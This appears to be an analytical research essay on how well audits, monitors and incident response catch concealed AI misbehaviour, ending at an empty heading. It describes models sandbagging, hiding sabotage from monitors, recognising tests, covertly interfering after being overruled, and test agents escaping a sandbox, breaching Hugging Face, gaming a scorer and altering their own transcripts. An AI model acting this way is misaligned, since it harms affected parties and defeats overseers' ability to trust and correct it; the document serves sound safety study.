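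After release, a developer can review randomly chosen pieces of real work. If the model can't predict which ones, it can't save its misbehaviour for the others, and the rule of three again applies to any misbehaviour the reviewers can recognise. But the sample may contain few occasions that matter. A model might wait for an unusual opportunity, just as a bookkeeper waiting to steal one very large payment would look honest in any number of randomly chosen small ones.

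### How much a clean audit should change a belief

The rule of three treats misbehaviour as something that happens at a steady rate. An auditor may instead want to know whether a particular model is hiding something at all. Bayes' rule gives the answer if we can put numbers on two things, the probability of concealment before the audit and the audit's catch rate. If $\pi$ is the prior probability, $c$ is the catch rate and the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

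$$\frac{\pi(1-c)}{\pi(1-c) + (1-\pi)}.$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are hiding something, so the prior probability of concealment is 10%. All 900 honest models pass the audit, as does every concealing model it misses.

| Catch rate | Concealing models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a model with a clean result is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
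| 20% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

A clean audit is evidence against concealed misbehaviour only to the extent that the audit would have caught it. An audit that cannot detect a given kind of concealment leaves the probability of such misbehaviour unchanged, however long the audit took. Anthropic's argument from unobserved misbehaviour also depends on how likely the misbehaviour would have been to be observed if it had occurred.

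False alarms barely change what a clean result means, but they make a flag much weaker evidence of concealment. If the audit that catches 80% of concealing models also flags 10% of honest ones, 810 honest models and 20 concealing ones pass, so a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of concealing something. Of the 170 models flagged, only 80 are concealing anything.

The prior is a matter of judgement, and people who disagree about it will still disagree after the audit. If a model passes the 80% audit, someone who started with a 50% probability of concealment ends at about 17%, while someone who started at 10% ends at 2.2%. They should still agree on how strongly the result counts, because a pass divides the odds of concealment by five whatever the prior.

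Repeating an audit helps if each round has a fresh chance of catching the problem. A second clean result from an independent 80% audit would lower the probability that the model is concealing misbehaviour from 2.2% to about 0.4%. But a capable model may know how to defeat the audit. If the auditors think their method is equally likely to catch 80% of concealing models or none of them, one clean result lowers the probability only from 10% to 6.3%, and a second to 5.5%. No number of repeats can take it below about 5.3%, because they all share the same possible weakness. This seems to me the most important limit on clean results. After a few of them, the developer learns more from testing whether the audit can catch concealing models than from running it again.

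### Estimating the cases nobody saw

Caught cases can also help estimate how many were missed, if they come from two separate searches. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

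Suppose a company's automated monitors flag 40 cases of misbehaviour in a month. Staff independently report 10, of which 8 are also on the monitors' list. The monitors caught 8 of the 10 cases that staff found, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If 40 cases are 80% of the total, the total is

$$\frac{40 \times 10}{8} = 50.$$

The two lists together contain $40 + 10 - 8 = 42$ different cases, and an estimated 8 more are on neither list. The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. If the lists shared 5 cases instead of 8, the estimated total would be 80 rather than 50.

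The calculation assumes that the sources are independent and that every case is equally easy to catch. Concealment makes the second assumption especially doubtful. Suppose there were really 100 cases, 50 careless and 50 skilfully hidden. The monitors catch 80% of the careless cases and staff notice 20% of them, but neither finds any of the hidden ones. The monitors' list then has 40 cases and the staff's has 10, with about 8 on both if the two work independently on the careless cases. These are the same numbers as in the first example, so the estimate is again 50, but both sources have missed 58 cases instead of 8.

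The estimate is also too low when hidden cases are merely harder to find. Conspicuous cases tend to appear on both lists, and the large overlap makes each source look more thorough than it is. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software that separate teams write to do the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, and the versions do not fail as independently as engineers had hoped.

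Adding a third source helps if it can find cases that the others can't. For example, if monitors read an agent's messages and staff notice odd results, an accountant who reconciles bank statements might find thefts that left no trace in the messages or the results. A second monitor built on the same model as the first would mostly find the same cases, and the larger overlap would make the company more confident in an estimate that was still too low.

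## Experiments in which auditors look for a planted secret

Researchers can't tell from the caught cases how many others went undetected. Experimenters get around this by planting the secret themselves. A red team trains a model to have a hidden aim or ability, and a blue team investigates the model without being told what the secret is. In some experiments the blue team doesn't know whether there is a secret at all. Afterwards the red team reveals the answer, and the share of secrets that the blue team found is its catch rate.

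Planting a secret is the most direct way to measure a catch rate, because the red team knows what the auditors missed. If the experiment includes honest models, it also measures false alarms. But the result is specific to the secrets the red team chose, the access the auditors had and the hours they spent. A secret that arose by accident in training might be easier or harder to find.

### Anthropic's model with a hidden objective

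Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these games in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective involving reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first used invented documents to teach it that reward models give higher scores for about 50 strange habits, such as ending an answer with a film recommendation. They then trained it to exploit these supposed preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

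*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. This suggests that access matters a great deal, though one failed team is little evidence. The result also doesn't mean that auditors would catch 75% of hidden objectives in general, since all the teams were looking for the same one.

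Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from an openly available one and trained the copy to resist questioning. The copy almost never confessed, even to an automated questioner that had been given the secret. Two indirect ways of questioning had drawn relevant information from the original in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they got almost nothing from the copy. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the copy that accompanied the odd habits, but they already knew what they were looking for. They say they can't tell whether the pattern would have helped a team that didn't.

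### Finding deliberate underperformance

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities to decide how strictly to guard it. A model that sandbags, or does badly on these tests on purpose, could therefore end up with fewer safeguards than it needs. In December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an audit of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

In the main game of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the blue team received five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password, which the red team could use to prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring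 the models' internal activity. It then had 80 more person-hours in which it could also train the models.

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Blue team's confidence that it was, without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

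The blue team correctly classified one of the five models without training access and two with it. It caught one of the two sandbaggers without training access and the other with it. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar was fit for release.

The most useful method was to train a model briefly on a correct answer to the test. A single example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. But the method sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Yew, or on the one test where Oak underperformed. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have judged both cases correctly if it had tried the method on them.

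A developer who wants an accurate test score can give every model this brief training before the test, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now, without first finding out which models are sandbagging. They warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. They also point out that a few models and one blue team aren't enough to establish a catch rate.

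### Larger audits in 2026

AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it could make ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough to succeed. Every target model had a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure false alarms.

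The agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which automatically tries many varied prompts. Access to the model's internals helped less than one might expect from the 2025 game. It raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the targets that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the targets trained most strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often ignored good evidence, misread it or followed a false lead from a tool.

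The auditing agent's success depended about as much on how the red team had planted the behaviour as on the agent's tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs when the target had learned its behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% when the target had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training.

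Auditors do much better when the model isn't trying to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two honest models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier Anthropic agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours.

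The most discouraging result comes from a test in which auditors looked for sabotage in finished research projects instead of questioning a model. In November 2026, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had a human expert stand in for a dishonest AI. The expert carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Then 25 auditors performed 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of working time, AI assistance and unlimited computing power to rerun the experiments.

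Auditors were more suspicious of a randomly chosen sabotaged project than of a randomly chosen honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure, called AUROC, is written as 0.59, with an uncertainty range of 0.37 to 0.77. At one cut-off, auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. At those rates, a project with a 10% prior chance of sabotage would still have a 7.3% chance after passing the audit.

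Human auditors fully identified a given act of sabotage only 17% of the time. Several auditors looked at each project, yet for 16 of the 33 acts, none of them identified the sabotage even partly, so adding more auditors of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem. AI auditors probably did better, even though they couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified the sabotage 32% of the time and reached an AUROC of 0.73, but the comparison covers only ten experiments, so its lead over people could be chance. AI auditors also found some sabotage that every person had missed, which is a reason to use both.

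Shenoy and colleagues let their saboteur see the honest results before planning the sabotage, which was a large advantage. A real AI saboteur might have to guess how an experiment would turn out. But it could wait for an experiment that was easy to corrupt, and auditors identified even less sabotage when the human saboteur could choose the experiment.

### When a model recognises the test

Auditing a real model is harder still if the model can tell that it is being audited. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the newest model tested scored highest, and newer models are now in use.

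These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Their records of real use came from public collections, which probably differ from any one company's traffic.

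Developers more often count how many times a model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test, which can badly underestimate how often it recognises one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI's measurements of two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone counting only the mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant evaluation awareness that it doesn't always put into words.

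Some recent models often mention being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 did so in 14% of samples (*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, 2025). For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, Apollo found a rate of 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo had three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of another model because it mentioned being tested so often.

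A dispute over one of Astra's best results illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI built a test in which a model given a very hard or impossible task can cheat by attacking a system it has no permission to touch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra could have recognised the test. OpenAI's own data partly support this objection, because Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the task was impossible on purpose. But Sol also reasoned about the trap and still cheated much more often, so recognition alone probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

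OpenAI also compared the two models on 54,218 replayed tasks from its own staff, which look more like real work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This correction is sensible, but it can't remove tasks in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

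Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 was less deceptive overall in samples where it mentioned being tested, but the link disappeared within individual test scenarios. Awareness can also make a bad score hard to interpret, because a model may misbehave when it thinks nothing real is at stake. UK AISI saw Astra attack forbidden targets in simulated security exercises and couldn't tell how much the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation had influenced its behaviour.

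### Penalising the written reasoning

Reading the chain of thought is one of the main ways to find out why a model did something, but a developer could accidentally make it less reliable. If the developer penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, but it might also learn not to mention the ones it still takes.

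For example, the model might take 100 shortcuts and mention 90 of them before the penalty, then take 80 and mention 40 afterwards. The number of unmentioned shortcuts has risen from 10 to 40, even though mentions have fallen by more than half, which looks like a large improvement. A monitor that relies entirely on mentions could catch at most 90% of the shortcuts before the penalty and 50% after it. A penalty on certain words may simply make those words rarer, without the model intending to deceive anyone.

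Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. OpenAI measured how often its models follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. At similar lengths, GPT-5.5 followed them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade Astra's reasoning directly, and it is still looking for the cause of the increase.

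OpenAI also ran a version of the planted-secret experiment, in which it told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it from monitors. When the monitors could read only the model's reasoning, Astra evaded them substantially more often than Sol did. When a monitor designed to flag anything suspicious could also read the actions, evasion was close to zero. OpenAI's everyday monitoring did less well and sometimes failed to raise its most urgent alarm. Sandbagging is harder than sabotage to detect from a model's actions, because a deliberate failure can look like a genuine one. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

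### Models acting covertly in simulations

In most of these experiments, someone trained or ordered the model to hide something. Simulations test whether ordinary released models will do so unasked. In the main scenario of *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent works on a research project at an AI company. The team plans to train a model, and the agent believes the training will stop the model from saying that it withdraws consent. The agent has objected, and the project leader has overruled it.

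Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 runs. It did so covertly in 11 of them, changing the work while presenting it as normal. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open defiance was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs but told the team each time.

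Twenty runs per model is a small sample. The 95% range for Gemini's rate of covert sabotage in this scenario is about 34% to 74%, and a model with no covert runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. The set-up is also artificial in ways that make the rates a poor guide to ordinary use:

- Lynch and colleagues searched on purpose for situations that produce bad behaviour, and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might do worse in a version tailored to them.
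- The agent learned from prepared messages that it had spent two months on the project and had become its unofficial technical leader. It also read that the project leader had restricted its right to post after it objected twice.
- Another AI model ran the simulation, and GPT-5.5 classified the results.

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test, far more often than most of the other models did. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show that suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

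The simulation does show that a widely available model can hide its actions without being trained to. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Gemini left its interference out of the status report and admitted it only when the project leader asked specific questions about the run. Such questions won't always work. In a different simulation by Apollo, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in only 17 of 10,000, but Astra sometimes repeated the false claims when questioned afterwards.

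### Whether planted secrets resemble natural ones

Planted secrets may be unrealistically easy to find. The red team usually adds them with short, narrow extra training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a bad tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely and leave fewer traces. Auditors also know they will probably find something, so they may search harder than they would in a routine check.

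Planted secrets may also be unusually hard to find. A red team trains the model specifically to beat the auditors. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing that somebody could read. A model that worked out its own plan to underperform might leave written evidence, but it might also adapt when the auditors tried to draw out its real ability.

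Nobody knows which effect is larger. AuditBench's gap between 51.3% and 22.2% for the same 14 behaviours shows that results can depend heavily on details of training, which a developer wouldn't know for a secret nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend trying every auditing tool on many kinds of target. If a tool fails on planted secrets, a developer has little reason to trust it when it finds nothing, but success on one kind of planted secret supports that trust only modestly.

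### The lack of agreed examples of real deception

Some researchers hope to build a deception detector, a tool that would use a model's internal activity or answers to detect when the model is trying to deceive. To test one, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples do not yet exist, and that this is the main obstacle to progress.

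The concern here is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player who bluffs, however, acts because of what the opponent will believe, and would act differently if the opponent believed something else. A detector that works on instinctive deception might not work on strategic deception, which is the dangerous kind because a model that deceives strategically may also try to defeat ordinary tests.

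It is often unclear whether a model is planning to deceive or has learned a misleading habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and earned rewards when the final decision disfavoured certain nationalities. A monitor punished any open mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might have picked up harsher wording without any plan. To find out, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes with what it thinks others believe.

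Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional story that encourages deception, and the model may take this as an instruction to role-play a dishonest character. The simulation with Gemini has this weakness, even though Gemini referred in its written reasoning to what its colleagues would notice. A prompt can also change what a model believes. If a prompt includes the claim that a product passed its safety tests, a model that repeats the claim may believe it, even if it gives the opposite answer elsewhere. A researcher comparing the two answers could mistake an honest error for a lie.

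Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think that all of them help without being sufficient:

| Proposed solution | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intention | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Label examples by reading the chain of thought | This is sound for the models of 2025 but may fail for later ones |
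| Train deception into a model on purpose | The trained model's beliefs and motives are just as hard to establish |
| Collect cases from real use | Real cases have drawbacks of their own as test examples |
| Test on simple deception and hope that the detector also works on complex deception | Checking this requires examples of complex deception |

Relying on the chain of thought has since come to look weaker, because Astra's control over its reasoning suggests that labels based on what a model writes could become less accurate as models improve. Planted-secret experiments partly address this objection, because the red team knows which behaviour it planted, and auditors can find that behaviour without anyone having to decide whether it counts as deception.

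Much of control-based safety depends less on a model's intent than on what it does. A monitor that flags a false data label is useful whether the model lied or made a mistake. Smith and colleagues accept that existing tools can deal with deception that shows up in measurable behaviour. Their argument applies most strongly to a model that behaves well whenever anyone measures it. Developers would most want a detector of intent for such a model, but this is also the case where they have the fewest examples to test one on.

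## Real incidents and how long they took to detect and stop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had planted a secret in these agents or written a scenario to tempt them, so the records are evidence of how long a developer took to notice and stop real misbehaviour. The alert that led OpenAI to act came almost eleven days after the agents' first forbidden message in the July tests.

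The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, because it wanted to measure their full ability. It relied instead on a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model it never planned to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

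### The attack on Hugging Face

The trouble began two months before the attack, while OpenAI was still training the research model. All times below are UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | During a training run, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using these messages and agents reaching the internet without permission |
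| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and decide not to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over a shared software server, and switch it off |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents exchange messages again |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents break into an outside system, which belongs to a customer of the cloud company Modal |
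| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |

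OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack. The leaders who dealt with the July outage either did not know that agents were messaging one another or did not see why it mattered, although a team at OpenAI had noticed the messaging in May. The leaders treated the outage as a security problem with one server. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages, but the agents were in contact again within about a day of the restart.

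Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI control, later investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched had been in contact with each other. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents using the message board joined it.

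The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that probably could not be done with the flaw they were supposed to exploit. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the ones they already had.

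This motive is less sinister than a plan to escape human control, but the agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning about the attack: "This is arguably unauthorized." Some agents refused on ethical grounds to take part. Others had doubts but went ahead after another agent told them to.

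The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, but agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This could lead to a shared failure, because an intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with both the monitoring and the systems it protects.

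### Detection time and response time

How long OpenAI took to detect the misbehaviour depends on what counts as its start.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First message in training, 12 May | An OpenAI team notices, late May | About 2 weeks |
| First message after the restart, 8 July | Alert on 19 July | 10 days 20 hours |
| First break-in at an outside system, 9 July | Alert on 19 July | 10 days 4 hours |
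| First data taken from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | Alert on 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert on 19 July | Staff begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The late-May observation suggests that OpenAI's problem was more with response than detection. If we count that observation as the first flag, detection took about two weeks, and nearly eight more weeks passed before staff stopped the tests for good. This reading also fits what happened on 27 June, when a tool flagged suspicious activity and staff correctly traced it to the agents but let the run continue. Faster detection would not have helped while the people who received the warning thought the activity was harmless.

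The alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI staff connected their agents to the attack on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned about the attack only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the breach well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

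Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems came after the alert. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 on 19 July, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the tool had flagged them, and took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59. They solved one of their assigned tasks at 17:34, three minutes before staff began to stop them. If OpenAI had responded within an hour of the alert, it would probably have prevented all of this, even with detection just as slow.

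Five hours and 34 minutes is also the shortest reasonable measure of OpenAI's response time, because staff only began stopping the tests at 17:37. They finished blocking new ExploitGym runs on 20 July. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but because it didn't know everywhere those models were running, it missed another version and didn't shut that one down until 29 July.

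Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner. Its AI-assisted monitoring picked up the intrusion, and the company locked the agents out about two days after they first took data from its servers. Those two days were a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. Its investigators also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own machines, and now advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

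Hugging Face may have had some luck, because the attack was already fading when the company acted on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped running at once, including the most important organisers of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably ended them. Nobody can tell how much further the agents would have got by 13 July if they had kept running.

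OpenAI has since set tighter limits and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, because the tests now stop by default when staff are unsure. The attack on Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to grow from code running on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers, so a one-hour limit could have made a large difference if staff had met it.

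Faster detection does little to reduce the total time when stopping an agent takes much longer than detecting it. Suppose a monitor flags an agent after 15 minutes and staff need another 150 minutes to stop it. Instant detection would cut the total only from 165 minutes to 150.

### What the outside investigators could and could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought. To check whether important agents were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. This is good evidence about agents that used the board, but searching for those agents would not find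 one that misbehaved alone.

Agents altered some of their own records, which is the most important finding for concealment. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those evaluated, did not fully match what the agent had done. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In every explanation the investigators saw, the agent's aim was to fool the automated scorer, and it did not mention fooling people. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents had made no comparable effort to disguise their reasoning.

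The investigators looked for subtler alterations and found none, but they may have missed some, because more skilful alterations are harder to spot. The agents therefore altered at least 7% of the transcripts. A record altered to fool a scorer would also mislead a person who relied on it, whatever the agent intended.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account of the tampering, writing that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered passages in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Both accounts could be right if the graders and monitors read a different record, but then it matters a great deal which record a future investigator receives. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before they published their own, so they could not comment on the difference.

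The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of an AI analyst lying, but were not confident they would have noticed one. They also note that reading the transcripts might have made the analysts more inclined to collude with the agents they were studying.

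The broad account seems reliable despite this weakness. The number of messages, the timing and the break-in at Hugging Face don't depend on an AI analyst's judgement, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. Claims about motives and the absence of subtle tampering are less certain, because they depend more on which passages the analysts chose and how they summarised them. The investigators expect that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but nobody could have read so much material in six days.

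Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigators also could not question the research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Their seven agreed questions did not cover whether the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI could remove confidential information, and the investigators state that they disclosed any other removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

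The outside reviewers' findings changed as they got more access. They planned a single two-day visit, for which OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set, and they substantially revised their report each time. If the review had ended after the first visit, it would have been considerably less accurate, though just as independent.

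### Whether monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read the chain of thought of most of its internal coding agents and in many training runs, but not in the tests where the attack began. It has since run its monitors on the records, and says the system it now uses would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

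This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and kept at it for days. But the statement is about the system OpenAI was using in late August, after the attack. During its investigation, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the test may overstate how well it would catch an unfamiliar incident. A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood on 7 July, or try the new one on an incident that nobody had used to improve it.

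The prediction also covers only the alert. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to stop the tests, which staff had declined to do after the alert of 27 June. A day would have been more than enough time if staff had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, when they took about five and a half hours. The outcome would then have depended on whether the alert persuaded them that something was seriously wrong. An alert from a chain-of-thought monitor might well have been more persuasive than the June alert, because it could have shown staff an agent's own description of its plan.

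An alert a day before the Hugging Face breach might still have been too late for the Modal customer. Agents broke into that customer's system at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before they first took data from Hugging Face's servers. An alert at the first message on 8 July would have given staff 16 and a half hours to prevent the break-in at the Modal customer. An alert 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have been consistent with OpenAI's statement, but it would have come about 14 hours after that break-in.

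A monitor also has to avoid raising too many false alarms. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so the monitor has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones across tens of thousands of runs. A monitor that flags nearly everything would have caught this incident, but staff would soon have started to ignore its alerts. Showing that a monitor catches one known attack in a replay doesn't measure how often it would have raised false alarms.

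The prediction also depends on agents still writing down their intentions, as the research model did even when it planned to deceive the scorer. Models with more control over their reasoning, such as GPT-6 Astra, may not do this.

OpenAI also found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The harm might not have fallen by the same factor. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others, so a single failure among thousands of agents could have been enough to start the attack. No outside party has checked any of these claims, since the investigators' remit did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

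### Incidents at Anthropic

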